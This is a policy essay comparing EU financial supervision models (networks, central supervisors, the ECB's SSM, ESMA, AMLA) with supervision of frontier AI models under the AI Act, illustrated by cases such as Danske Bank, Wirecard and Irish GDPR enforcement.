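# From national networks to a central supervisor: EU financial supervision and frontier AI

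## National supervisors, networks and central supervisors

Financial supervisors in the European Union check that banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms follow the rules and stay sound. National authorities did nearly all of this work for most of the single market's history, but since 2011 the EU has moved parts of it to its own bodies. The European Central Bank (ECB) now supervises the largest euro-area banks, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Most financial firms still answer to a national authority. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also divides supervision between EU and national authorities, but in a different way.

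### Rules, supervision and enforcement

EU legislators make the rules for banks, such as the minimum amount of capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Supervision, as the European Parliament's *European System of Financial Supervision* explains, is the oversight meant to ensure that firms apply such rules properly. The Council of the EU's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* describes it as regular checks that banks are fit to operate. For each large euro-area bank, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, a team of ECB and national staff follows the bank's risks on an ongoing basis, and the ECB can require the bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum. The bank need not have broken any rule. Enforcement begins when an authority suspects a breach, for example that a bank has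 reported false capital figures. The authority then investigates and imposes a penalty.

Supervision means that a public authority continuously checks a firm and can demand changes before harm occurs, while enforcement means investigating and penalising a breach after someone suspects it. The two overlap in practice. The ECB also sanctions banks and can withdraw their licences, and an enforcement agency has to monitor a market to some extent to spot possible breaches. The difference is that a supervisor examines firms routinely, without waiting for a suspected breach.

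Under the AI Act, rules came before both enforcement and supervision. Developers of the most capable AI models must, among other things, evaluate those models and address risks of large-scale harm. These duties started to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For a year, nobody could compel compliance. The Commission can now enforce the rules, for example by opening a case against a developer it suspects of skipping an evaluation. Supervision would be more like having officials who follow the developer from one model to the next, read test results as they come in, and can ask for stronger safeguards even when nobody has alleged a breach.

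The word "supervision" in a statute is weak evidence that anyone is doing regular checks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the set of amendments to the AI Act usually called the AI Omnibus, uses the single phrase "supervision and enforcement" when it assigns tasks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### The passport and home-country control

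A financial firm can sell across the EU on one licence, so which authority checks it matters well beyond that authority's own country. The European Banking Authority's *Passporting and supervision of branches* sets out the principle that only the home member state's authorities decide on an authorisation, which is valid throughout the EU. An insurer with an Austrian licence can open a branch in Lyon, or sell policies to customers in Lisbon without an office there. It notifies its supervisor of the plan but needs no French or Portuguese licence. *Passporting for credit institutions, insurance undertakings and investment firms*, from Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA), calls this the "single licence principle", though it is commonly known as the passport.

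Home-country control is the supervisory side of the same bargain. The state that authorised the firm supervises it for the whole EU market, and the other states accept the result. The firm saves itself 26 further licensing procedures. In exchange, the customers in Lisbon depend on how well an authority in Vienna does its job, and that authority answers to Austrian politicians and not to Portuguese ones. (Euro-area banks are now an exception of sorts, since the ECB grants and withdraws their licences.)

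Home-country control is poorly suited to AI developers. The AI Act has no passport for them, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code for such models. Of these, only Mistral, which is French, has an obvious home state in the EU. Home-country control would therefore leave most of the important developers without a supervisor, or assign them to whichever country hosts their European subsidiary.

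### Ways to organise supervision

In the simplest arrangement, each national authority supervises the firms in its own territory and has to do little more for other authorities than share information. This is adequate as long as firms operate in only one country, but large financial firms have worked across borders for some time.

In a network, each national supervisor still makes decisions for its own territory but coordinates with the others through a committee or an agency. Most of EU finance works this way. *Regulation (EU) No 513/2011* refers to a "network of national financial supervisors" working with three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the EBA for banking, ESMA for securities markets and EIOPA for insurance and pensions. The ESAs draft technical standards, issue guidelines, coordinate stress tests, and have certain powers in emergencies, when national authorities disagree,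 or when one of them breaches EU law. Each ESA's main decision-making body is a board that includes the head of every member state's supervisor, according to the European Parliament fact sheet. The national supervisors therefore largely govern the body that coordinates them. EU data protection also relies on a network. National authorities enforce the law and must cooperate on cross-border cases, while a European board issues guidance and opinions.

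A central supervisor is an EU-level body that takes binding decisions addressed directly to firms. The clearest example is a small one, ESMA's supervision of credit rating agencies. National authorities at first supervised these agencies together in groups called supervisory colleges, with ESMA and its predecessor in a supporting role. According to BaFin, the German financial supervisor, EU legislators then gave ESMA sole responsibility. ESMA now registers, supervises and sanctions the agencies.

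The ECB and national authorities share banking supervision. The ECB directly supervises more than 100 significant banks, which hold about 85% of banking assets in the participating countries, through joint teams that include national officials. National authorities supervise the remaining 2,000 or so banks. The ECB oversees these indirectly and can take over direct supervision of any of them at any time. This system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), is the usual reference point for proposals to create a central supervisor in other fields, and it has already been copied. For example, the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) plans to select 40 firms for direct supervision and to supervise others indirectly.

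| Step | Date | What changed | Resulting form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamfalussy committees | 2001–2004 | National supervisors of securities markets, banks and insurers began coordinating through three EU committees | Network |
| ESAs | January 2011 | The EBA, ESMA and EIOPA replaced the committees | Network with stronger agencies |
| ESMA and rating agencies | July 2011 | ESMA took over supervision of credit rating agencies | Central |
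| SSM | November 2014 | The ECB took over the largest euro-area banks | Mixed |
| AMLA | Operating since 2025; direct supervision from 2028 | AMLA is to supervise selected high-risk, cross-border firms | Mixed |
| Market integration and supervision package | Proposed December 2025 | ESMA would supervise more market firms directly | Mixed |

The committees take their name from Alexandre Lamfalussy, the Belgian central banker whose report led to them. The ESAs replaced them on 1 January 2011, according to Financial Regulation International's *The turning point for the European financial sector*. ESMA (2016) says it took over supervision of rating agencies in July 2011, while BaFin dates the full transfer to October of that year, once the colleges had completed pending registrations. The SSM started on 4 November 2014, according to the Bundesbank's *Single Supervisory Mechanism Banking supervision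 in the European Union*. AMLA has existed in law since June 2024 and, according to eucrim's *AMLA Kicks Off Work*, assumed its powers on 1 July 2025, but it will not supervise any firms directly before 2028.

The last row is still only a proposal. It would move supervision of significant cross-border market infrastructure and crypto-asset firms to ESMA, which described the change as affecting a "limited subset" of capital markets, with the rest staying under national supervision (ESMA, 2025). EU finance ministers agreed their position on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). It keeps the transfer, but only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would come under ESMA immediately (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only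 after the Parliament had agreed its own position.

Each step in the table had its own cause, usually a scandal or a crisis, and the steps did not lead steadily towards central supervision. The ESAs, for example, left day-to-day supervision of banks to national authorities. Still, centralisation may have some momentum. A legal article, *The evolution of ESMA and direct supervision*, speculated that ESMA's record with the firms it already supervised could gradually lead to more centralisation. The 2025 proposal is consistent with this, and ESMA cited its almost 15 years of experience as a direct supervisor when it welcomed the proposal.

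### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained core that can perform many different tasks. An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and often runs on a general-purpose model that another company made.

The Commission has exclusive competence over the models and acts through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, supervise most systems. They cover many of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. They can demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrective measures and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Member states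 may pick one authority or several. According to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief on Poland's plans, 19 states had designated or proposed authorities by early 2026, and 17 of them had spread the work over several existing regulators. France planned to involve 14.

The European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, sits between the two levels to advise and coordinate. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the arrangement a hybrid model and relays researchers' view that the decentralised part still dominates. That was a fair description of the Act as a whole when the paper was written in March 2026, but it was never true of the supervision of models, and it has since become less true of systems.

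The AI Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model, and over systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control of some systems in the first category, including those in products that already have their own EU safety law, those for critical infrastructure, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

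If a developer offers a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a software company in Milan builds a recruitment tool on that model, an Italian authority supervises the tool while the AI Office remains responsible for the model. interface pointed out that there was no clear guidance on how joint investigations would work in such a case. For systems in the AI Office's own remit, however, the Omnibus lets a national authority that suspects a breach ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

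The SSM divides banks, mainly by size, between those the ECB supervises directly and those national authorities supervise directly, so a bank knows which group it is in. The AI Act instead divides supervision by AI model and system. A company that builds one product on its own model and a second on a competitor's may face the AI Office for the first and several national authorities for the second.

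### Frontier AI and the legal category

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities and dangers regulators know least about. It is not a term of EU law, and the AI Act's nearest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) describes these as "the most advanced" models and lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks their developers must address.

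The legal category does not match the frontier exactly. Its threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, so it also includes models that were impressive a few years ago and no longer are. The Act also applies to models that a company places on the EU market, but a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before that, which makes early checks harder.

With those qualifications, the EU already has a central enforcer for frontier models, in the sense of a body that can address binding decisions directly to firms. The EU set it up without a network of national authorities having failed first. The AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Lawfare describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

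It is doubtful whether the AI Office is a supervisor in the sense that the ECB is. The ECB decides whether a bank may open, keeps a standing team on each large bank, and can tighten a bank's requirements without first proving a breach. A power to request documents and levy fines can support such work, or it can be used only after something goes wrong. What would have to change in the AI Office's powers, resources and position inside the Commission for it to supervise frontier developers as the ECB supervises banks?

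## Why networks of national supervisors fail

A national supervisor that acts against a firm in its own country bears nearly all the burden, while people in other countries get much of the benefit. It therefore has a reason to hold back even when its staff are competent and the rules are clear. A committee of such supervisors is unlikely to correct this, because its members all have the same reason to hold back.

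### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose an authority suspects that one of its banks is heading for trouble. It could prevent the harm by acting now, for example by making the bank give up a risky line of business. Let L be the harm this would prevent across the whole EU, and C the cost of acting. C includes lost jobs and tax revenue, a possible lawsuit from the bank, and the anger of ministers who think of the bank as a national asset. Almost all of that falls on the home country. Only a share of the harm does, because many of the bank's customers and creditors live elsewhere. Call that share s, a number between 0 and 1. An authority that weighs only its own country's interests acts if

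s × L > C,

whereas a supervisor that weighs the interests of the whole Union acts if

L > C.

They disagree whenever L is larger than C but smaller than C/s. The figures below are invented, in millions of euros.

| Illustrative case | s | L | C for the home country | s × L | National supervisor | Union-wide supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly domestic bank | 0.9 | 500 | 200 | 450 | Acts | Acts |
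| Cross-border bank | 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 100 | Does not act | Acts |
| Bank with half the harm at home | 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 250 | Acts | Acts |
| The same bank, if it might leave | 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 250 | Does not act | Acts |

For the cross-border bank, the national supervisor would act only if the harm exceeded €1 billion (€200 million divided by 0.2). It would leave harm between €200 million and €1 billion uncorrected, although the Union as a whole would gain from correcting it. The two supervisors agree on the mostly domestic bank, so the model predicts this problem mainly where firms work across borders.

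The last row adds competition for firms. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a strict decision will drive the bank to move its licence to another member state, which would cost the home country €400 million in jobs and taxes. That adds €100 million to the expected cost of acting, so the authority no longer acts. A Union-wide supervisor can ignore this item, since the jobs and taxes only move from one member state to another.

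The countries that would suffer the rest of the harm have strong reason to want action, but under home-country control the home authority decides. Most of what they know about the firm comes from that authority. If it has not examined the firm closely, it has little to pass on, and if it has chosen to leave the firm alone, it has a reason to describe the firm favorably. Host countries could in theory pay the home country to act, but supervisors have no means of making such a deal.

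An EU agency could intervene, but the European Supervisory Authorities take their main decisions through boards of national supervisors. Members who vote to condemn a colleague may later be under investigation themselves. They also lose little by being lenient, because their own country usually suffers only a small share of any harm.

National supervisors have a legal duty to apply EU law regardless of who benefits, and many do so despite the temptation described above. Establishing how often supervisors give in to it requires evidence.

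### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, admitted in 2018 that €200 billion of suspicious transactions had flowed through its Tallinn branch between 2007 and 2015, Gronholt-Pedersen (2019) reported for Reuters. That was roughly ten times Estonia's annual economic output at the time.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch was legally part of the bank, so Denmark's supervisor, Finanstilsynet, was responsible for including it in checks of the bank's governance and soundness. Anti-money-laundering law placed more responsibility on the country where the branch did business, which brought in Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon. The Danish authority could regard dirty money in Tallinn as mainly an Estonian matter, while the Estonian authority was looking at one branch of a bank that the Danish authority supervised. After the scandal broke, each publicly blamed the other.

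Finantsinspektsioon forced Danske to close its high-risk portfolio of non-resident customers in 2015, according to Willkie's *European Banking authority says Estonian and Danish regulators did not violate EU* (2019). By then the flows had been running for about eight years.

The European Commission asked the EBA in September 2018 to examine whether the two authorities had themselves broken EU law. In such cases, a panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from uninvolved countries investigates and can propose a formal recommendation. The EBA's full board then accepts or rejects it by simple majority.

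The panel proposed a recommendation finding that both authorities had breached two banking directives and the third anti-money-laundering directive between 2007 and 2014, according to EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019). EBA staff had identified four breaches. European CEO, citing the Financial Times, reported that a leaked 45-page draft criticised lapses in due diligence and in the monitoring of the bank's governance.

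The board rejected the draft on 16 April 2019, but the voting record became public only in October 2021. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported that only France voted in favour. Thirteen authorities voted against, including the Danish and Estonian ones, and the other 14 abstained or were absent. The panel that proposed the draft had included six national supervisors, so at least five of them did not vote for it in the full board.

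Board members did give legal reasons. According to the EBA's letter to the Commission, some saw failings in hindsight but no breach of law, and many thought the directives' duties to supervise and cooperate were not clear and unconditional enough to support a finding of breach. The minutes, as described in Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021), show that members doubted some of the facts and objected to the draft's reliance on information from a non-EU country. Many also found that cooperation between the two authorities "seemed good", which is hard to reconcile with their public quarrel. Jesper Berg, who headed the Danish authority, told MLex that the size of the majority proved there had been no breach.

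Conflicts of interest among the voters weaken Berg's argument. The European Ombudsman's February 2022 *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access* concluded that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. It also cites the EU's auditors, who found written evidence that people had tried to lobby panel members during their deliberations. The EBA replied that its founding law, as the Commission had explained it, did not allow it to exclude any member from a vote. Rules introduced in January 2020 now require members with such a conflict to abstain.

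Those rules would not have changed the result, because without Denmark and Estonia the vote would have been eleven to one. According to Sven Giegold in *Danske Bank*, members of the European Parliament had wanted an independent executive board to decide whenever the supervisors had a conflict of interest, but member states blocked this as a restriction on their sovereignty. Giegold was a Green member of the parliament and a leading critic of the vote. The scandal later became part of the case for the Anti-Money Laundering Authority.

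It is unclear from the vote alone whether the supervisors had sincere legal doubts or were protecting each other. The directives were vague about a supervisor's duties to its counterparts in other member states, and the same board has been willing to condemn a national authority. In July 2018 it approved a recommendation against Malta's anti-money-laundering authority over Pilatus Bank. But a draft finding against two supervisors at once came only after the largest laundering scandal in Europe, and only one of their peers supported it.

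### Wirecard and a Maltese crypto licence

Peer review is the networks' milder tool. Supervisors assess a fellow supervisor and publish recommendations, without finding that it broke the law.

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. The Commission asked ESMA to investigate the same day. ESMA's review, 189 pages long according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020), covered Germany's supervision of the company's financial reporting since January 2015. BaFin, the state supervisor, shared that work with FREP, a panel that examined the accounts of listed companies.

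ESMA (2020) identified deficiencies in BaFin's independence from the government and the companies it oversaw, in how BaFin and FREP monitored the market, and in FREP's examinations. For instance, BaFin knew too little about its own employees' shareholdings. Strict confidentiality rules may also have kept the two bodies from sharing information, according to EU Reporter, and teams inside BaFin coordinated poorly. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' association, welcomed the review but complained that it had left out BaFin's handling of press warnings. It said BaFin's only visible response to the Financial Times's detailed reporting in 2019 was legal action against the newspaper.

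The model only partly fits Wirecard. Wirecard was listed in Frankfurt and had many German shareholders, so Germany bore a substantial share of the harm, and a low s cannot explain why BaFin did not act. A high C may explain it, since Wirecard was a rare German technology success and a member of the country's leading share index. But weak procedures also explain a good deal, and a central supervisor can have those too. The other national supervisors examined Germany's performance only after the money was gone.

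Malta's case concerned licensing, an earlier stage in a firm's life, and fits the model better. Under the EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets, crypto firms need a national licence, which carries a passport to operate across the EU. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* explains that this makes each national authority a gatekeeper for the entire single market.

Malta issued MiCA licences quickly, and CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* cites a Reuters report in which a senior regulatory official asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could check so many applicants so fast.

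ESMA's board opened a review of a single Maltese authorisation in April 2025 and published the results that July, without naming the firm. The reviewers judged that the Maltese authority, the MFSA, fully met expectations on staff and resources but only partially met them in its authorisation process, BusinessNow reported. Several "material issues" remained open when the MFSA granted the licence. The reviewers did not understand why the MFSA had not made the firm fix them during the application, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. An authority has the most leverage over a firm before it grants the licence, and the MFSA had enough staff to use that leverage.

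MFSA (2025) responded that it was largely meeting expectations, and that this supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction in regulating and supervising fast-growing sectors such as digital assets. One licence proves little about a whole system, and no harm to customers had come to light. But two months later the French, Austrian and Italian supervisors asked for ESMA to supervise significant crypto firms directly. They cited major differences in how national authorities were applying the same rules, according to Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025).

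### The same banks under two supervisors

None of these cases shows what a different supervisor would have done with the same firm, but American banking offers something close to an experiment. State-chartered banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the law makes the two take turns, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The bank and the rules stay the same, and neither the bank nor the supervisors choose whose turn it is.

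*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the confidential ratings that US federal and state supervisors gave the same bank as they took turns examining it, on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly undid this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests that they had been slower to admit problems to the states.

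Tougher supervision is not necessarily better, but the states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones also had more bank failures and lower repayment of government assistance. The researchers attributed the leniency partly to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to local economic conditions, and to some extent to their more limited resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners are lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. A state that worries about local lending and jobs behaves much as the inequality predicts, since it faces a large C and considers only part of L.

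Moving decisions to the centre creates its own problem if local supervisors still collect the information. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2021), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, modelled a central agency that makes all the decisions but relies on local supervisors to inspect the banks. Inspection takes effort, and local supervisors have less reason to make that effort if they expect the agency to be stricter than they would like.

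If the centre intervenes in the cross-border bank in the table, the Union gains €300 million, but the home country loses €100 million because it pays €200 million to avoid €100 million of harm. Its supervisor would therefore rather not find the evidence that triggers the intervention. Banks that expect fewer inspections may take more risk. In the model, a tougher centre also raises standards, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger. Centralisation is safest when the central supervisor can gather information itself.

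### Ireland and data protection

Data protection follows a similar pattern. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads on the company's cross-border cases. For most of the large American platforms, that country is Ireland, whose economy depends heavily on them.

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, repeat two criticisms of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The campaign group noyb calculated that the commission closes 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the Irish parliament in March 2026 that it had never completed an inquiry into Google. They also note that in 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines, while a dozen member states issued fewer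 than ten each. These counts are a poor measure of toughness, because one fine can be larger than hundreds of others combined.

The Irish authority disputes the inference drawn from the complaints figure. Helen Dixon, then its head, argued before an Irish parliamentary committee in 2021 that the law requires the authority to handle complaints but not to issue a formal decision on each, and that it often settles them. The authority has also issued some of the largest fines in the GDPR's history, including €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023.

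That fine supports both sides. Ireland's draft decision contained no fine. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, ordered Ireland to impose one. So a network can overrule a home authority when its members have a binding vote and their own residents are among those harmed. The EBA's board was voting on whether colleagues had broken the law, which is much less comfortable. But the data protection board could act only after Ireland had investigated and produced a draft, and nobody else could make Ireland do that quickly.

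### The AI Act's national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems. By interface's count, nine had done so in early 2026, ten had proposals pending and eight had announced nothing. Marcelin found only eight countries on the Commission's public list of contact points in March 2026, and the Commission marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting a final national decision.

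Progress since then has been slow. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine states had designated both required types of authority by 17 June 2026, 12 had done part of the work and six had named none. Germany was in the middle group until its implementing law took effect on 29 July, as Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reported, bringing the number of complete designations to at least ten. Even a completed designation may have little practical effect. The tracker lists Denmark as complete because of a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had no national supervisor in place and no route for complaints.

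Most states have divided the work among existing regulators. Finland uses its energy, transport and medicines agencies, among others. A Dutch draft law names ten bodies, including the central bank. Ireland has 13 or 15, depending on the count, and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner. Poland chose to create a new commission, and its digital ministry argued that scattered authorities would compete for the same few experts. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the ten-year budget fell from about €105 million to about €65 million.

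CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts every product regulator that might encounter AI in its field. These include Greece's recycling agency, which in some circumstances could demand a high-risk system's source code. The law firm doubts that many of these bodies could understand the code. It also defends the principle of spreading supervision across sectoral regulators, because AI is used in every sector and a medicines agency understands medical devices better than a general AI regulator would.

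Each national authority can act against an AI system on its own market, wherever the provider is based, so no state has to wait for another as it would under home-country control. This removes the worst feature of the Danske case but leaves a different problem. Suppose it costs €2 million to investigate a recruitment tool sold across the EU, and action would prevent €10 million of harm. A country with a tenth of the users would gain only €1 million, so it waits for another country to investigate. If no country has more than a tenth of the users, none investigates. The inequality is the same, with the cost of the investigation in place of the lost jobs.

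When one authority restricts a system under the Act, others can object, and the Commission decides who is right. This is better than a vote among peers. But the procedure starts only when an authority has acted, so it does nothing about a case that all of them have left alone. Schrepel, who mapped national AI laws since 2021, sees uneven enforcement as a bigger test for the single market than differing national rules (*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, 2026).

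### Developers without a home supervisor

The mechanism needs some changes for frontier models. Among member states, only France, which is home to Mistral, would lose many jobs or much prestige by acting against a leading developer. France has about 15% of the EU's population. If harm from a Mistral model fell evenly across that population, a French supervisor that weighed only French interests would act only when the total harm was nearly seven times what France would lose by acting.

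A network would probably have done badly with the American companies too, for the reasons seen in data protection and in the recruitment example. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through Irish companies, so a lead-authority rule would have put Irish authorities in charge of both. A rule that let every authority act would have left each of 27 countries to pay for its own evaluation of the same model, with most of the benefit going to the other 26. The case for central supervision of frontier models therefore rests more on shared costs and scarce expertise than on the risk that home supervisors protect their own companies. In practice, the Commission already does this work. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in autumn 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

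The same inequality applies to the EU as a whole. The harm L from a dangerous model could be worldwide, and the EU would bear only part of it. The cost C to the EU of acting could include delayed access to the best models and trade retaliation from Washington. Zenner and Koomen say the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the United States was threatening tariffs. A central EU supervisor solves the problem between Paris and Lisbon, but when the firm is American, it still counts only part of L and faces a large C.

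The problem Carletti and colleagues describe also takes a different form with frontier AI. The AI Office relies largely on the developer, rather than on national inspectors, for its knowledge of a model. The developer has a stronger reason than any local supervisor to avoid finding evidence that would delay the model's release.

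## Which events moved supervision to EU level

National supervisors have had reasons to hold back for as long as financial firms have worked across borders, and EU governments accepted the results for decades. They handed the supervision of particular firms to an EU body only a few times, usually after a scandal or a bank rescue. But many scandals and rescues led to no transfer, so the bargains that governments struck afterwards explain the transfers better than the failures do.

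### The 2008 crisis and the de Larosière report

In autumn 2008 Fortis, a bank with large businesses in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, came close to collapse. The three governments agreed on a joint rescue and then, within a week, split the bank along national lines. Iceland belongs to the single market but not to the EU, so the Icelandic bank Landsbanki had been able to use the passport to collect deposits from around 400,000 British and Dutch savers. When it failed, Iceland's guarantee fund could not pay them, and the British and Dutch governments paid instead.

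The Commission asked Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the Bank of France, to lead a group that would propose reforms. The High-Level Group on supervision reported in February 2009 and harshly criticised national supervisors. In passages that Agence Europe quoted, the group found that international competition had made supervisors reluctant to act alone, which is cost C in the earlier model. It also found that, once the crisis had begun, supervisors were too often unwilling to discuss it frankly.

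The group proposed a much milder change that left day-to-day supervision with national authorities. One new EU body, chaired by the ECB, would watch for risks to the whole financial system, and another would combine the work of national supervisors. The group rejected making the ECB a bank supervisor, partly because a supervisor in a crisis has to deal with finance ministries whose money is at stake, which could expose the central bank to political pressure. The ECB also had no authority over insurers, and several member states did not use the euro.

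EU leaders welcomed the plan at an emergency summit within days, and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, urged the Commission to carry it out quickly, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Leaders Back Financial Supervision Blueprint for Banks* (2009). Resistance came mainly from the British government, which did not want an EU body to make decisions that could cost British taxpayers money. In June 2009 the leaders agreed that the new authorities must not impinge on the fiscal responsibilities of member states. The concern was reasonable, because an order to keep a weak bank open, or to close it, can leave a finance ministry with a bill of billions, and the EU had no budget to share it. The three European Supervisory Authorities opened in January 2011, 22 months after the report, and national supervisors controlled their boards.

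Credit rating agencies were the exception. They had few defenders after giving top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and de Larosière's group had named them as firms that an EU authority could license and supervise directly. Three companies held most of the market, and no government would ever have to rescue one of them. The Commission argued in 2010 that rating services are not tied to a particular territory, because banks anywhere in the EU can use a rating. National supervisors also had little to lose, since the EU had only begun regulating the agencies in 2009. De Larosière's group had also named the infrastructure that clears and settles trades as a candidate for EU supervision. Governments did not move its supervision to EU level, because national supervisors had established roles there and financial centres had business to protect.

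### Rescue money in exchange for supervision

By June 2012 Italy and Spain were paying around 6 to 7 per cent to borrow, and Spain had asked the EU's rescue funds for up to €100 billion for its banks, according to *Post Summit Analysis* (2012) by the EPC, a Brussels think tank. Many people feared that the euro area would break up.

Weak banks and weak governments were weakening each other. Spanish banks held large amounts of Spanish government debt, so if investors doubted the government, that debt lost value and the banks weakened. If the banks weakened, investors expected the government to borrow more to rescue them, and doubted it further. An outside rescue could break this loop only if the money went straight to the banks, because a loan to the Spanish state would add to the debt that investors already feared.

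Euro-area leaders agreed on a plan for a single bank supervisor in the early hours of 29 June 2012. Under the Council of the EU's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012), the Commission would propose a supervisor involving the ECB, and governments would consider the proposal urgently by the end of the year. The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, could put capital directly into banks only once an effective supervisor existed.

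In the model of national incentives, a common fund gives governments a financial stake in how other countries supervise their banks. German taxpayers would cover part of the loss when a Spanish supervisor is lenient with a Spanish bank, whereas without the fund a German government loses little. Merkel expressed this concern as a demand for "control" before any funding, Fair Observer reported. The same commentary treated the rescue fund's direct involvement as the summit's key commitment and the single supervisor as the vaguer one, but the supervisor turned out to be the firmer commitment.

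In September 2012 the Commission proposed that the ECB supervise all of the euro area's roughly 6,000 banks. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, objected that no single authority could oversee so many. He also had a domestic interest to defend, since Germany had more than 400 savings banks, most of them under local public control, with their own mutual guarantee scheme and close ties to politicians of every party. France, whose banking sector consisted mostly of a few very large groups, lost nothing by insisting that the ECB cover every bank. The Commission and France also had the better evidence, because regional savings banks were at the centre of Spain's crisis. A VoxEU column that autumn called a compromise possible but difficult. In October, EU leaders asked for a fair balance between home and host countries (European Council (2012)).

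In December 2012, finance ministers agreed that the ECB would directly supervise banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some others that were especially important to their own country. Nearly all the German savings banks fell below that threshold. The ECB could also take over the supervision of any smaller bank, which met the Spanish objection, at least on paper. Britain and other countries outside the euro feared that the ECB's members would vote as a bloc in the European Banking Authority, so they obtained a rule that the Authority's main decisions also need a majority among the non-participating states. The ECB began supervising banks 28 months after the summit.

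The prospect of sharing the cost of bank failures was enough to move supervision to EU level, but most of the shared funding did not follow. In September 2012 the German, Dutch and Finnish finance ministers declared that losses from before the transfer of supervision should remain a national matter. Spain received about €41 billion for its banks, but as a loan to the state. From December 2014 the ESM could put up to €60 billion of capital directly into banks, but a decade later no bank had used this option. The Commission proposed a common deposit insurance scheme in 2015, and ten years later there was still no agreement on it. Banks do pay into a common fund for winding down failed lenders, so the euro area shares some of the cost.

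### Money laundering and a new authority

Governments gave the ECB responsibility for the soundness of banks and left checks against money laundering with national authorities. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a large Latvian bank, of money laundering on an institutional scale. Depositors withdrew their money, and the ECB, which already supervised the bank directly, declared it failing less than two weeks later. The ECB could judge whether the bank had enough cash but had no power to investigate where its customers' money came from.

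Danske Bank's admission followed that September. In 2019 the Commission published a study of failings at ten banks, and that November the finance ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain called for a central anti-money-laundering supervisor. Latvia had just lost a bank and much of its reputation as a financial centre, so its government had more to gain than lose from an outside supervisor.

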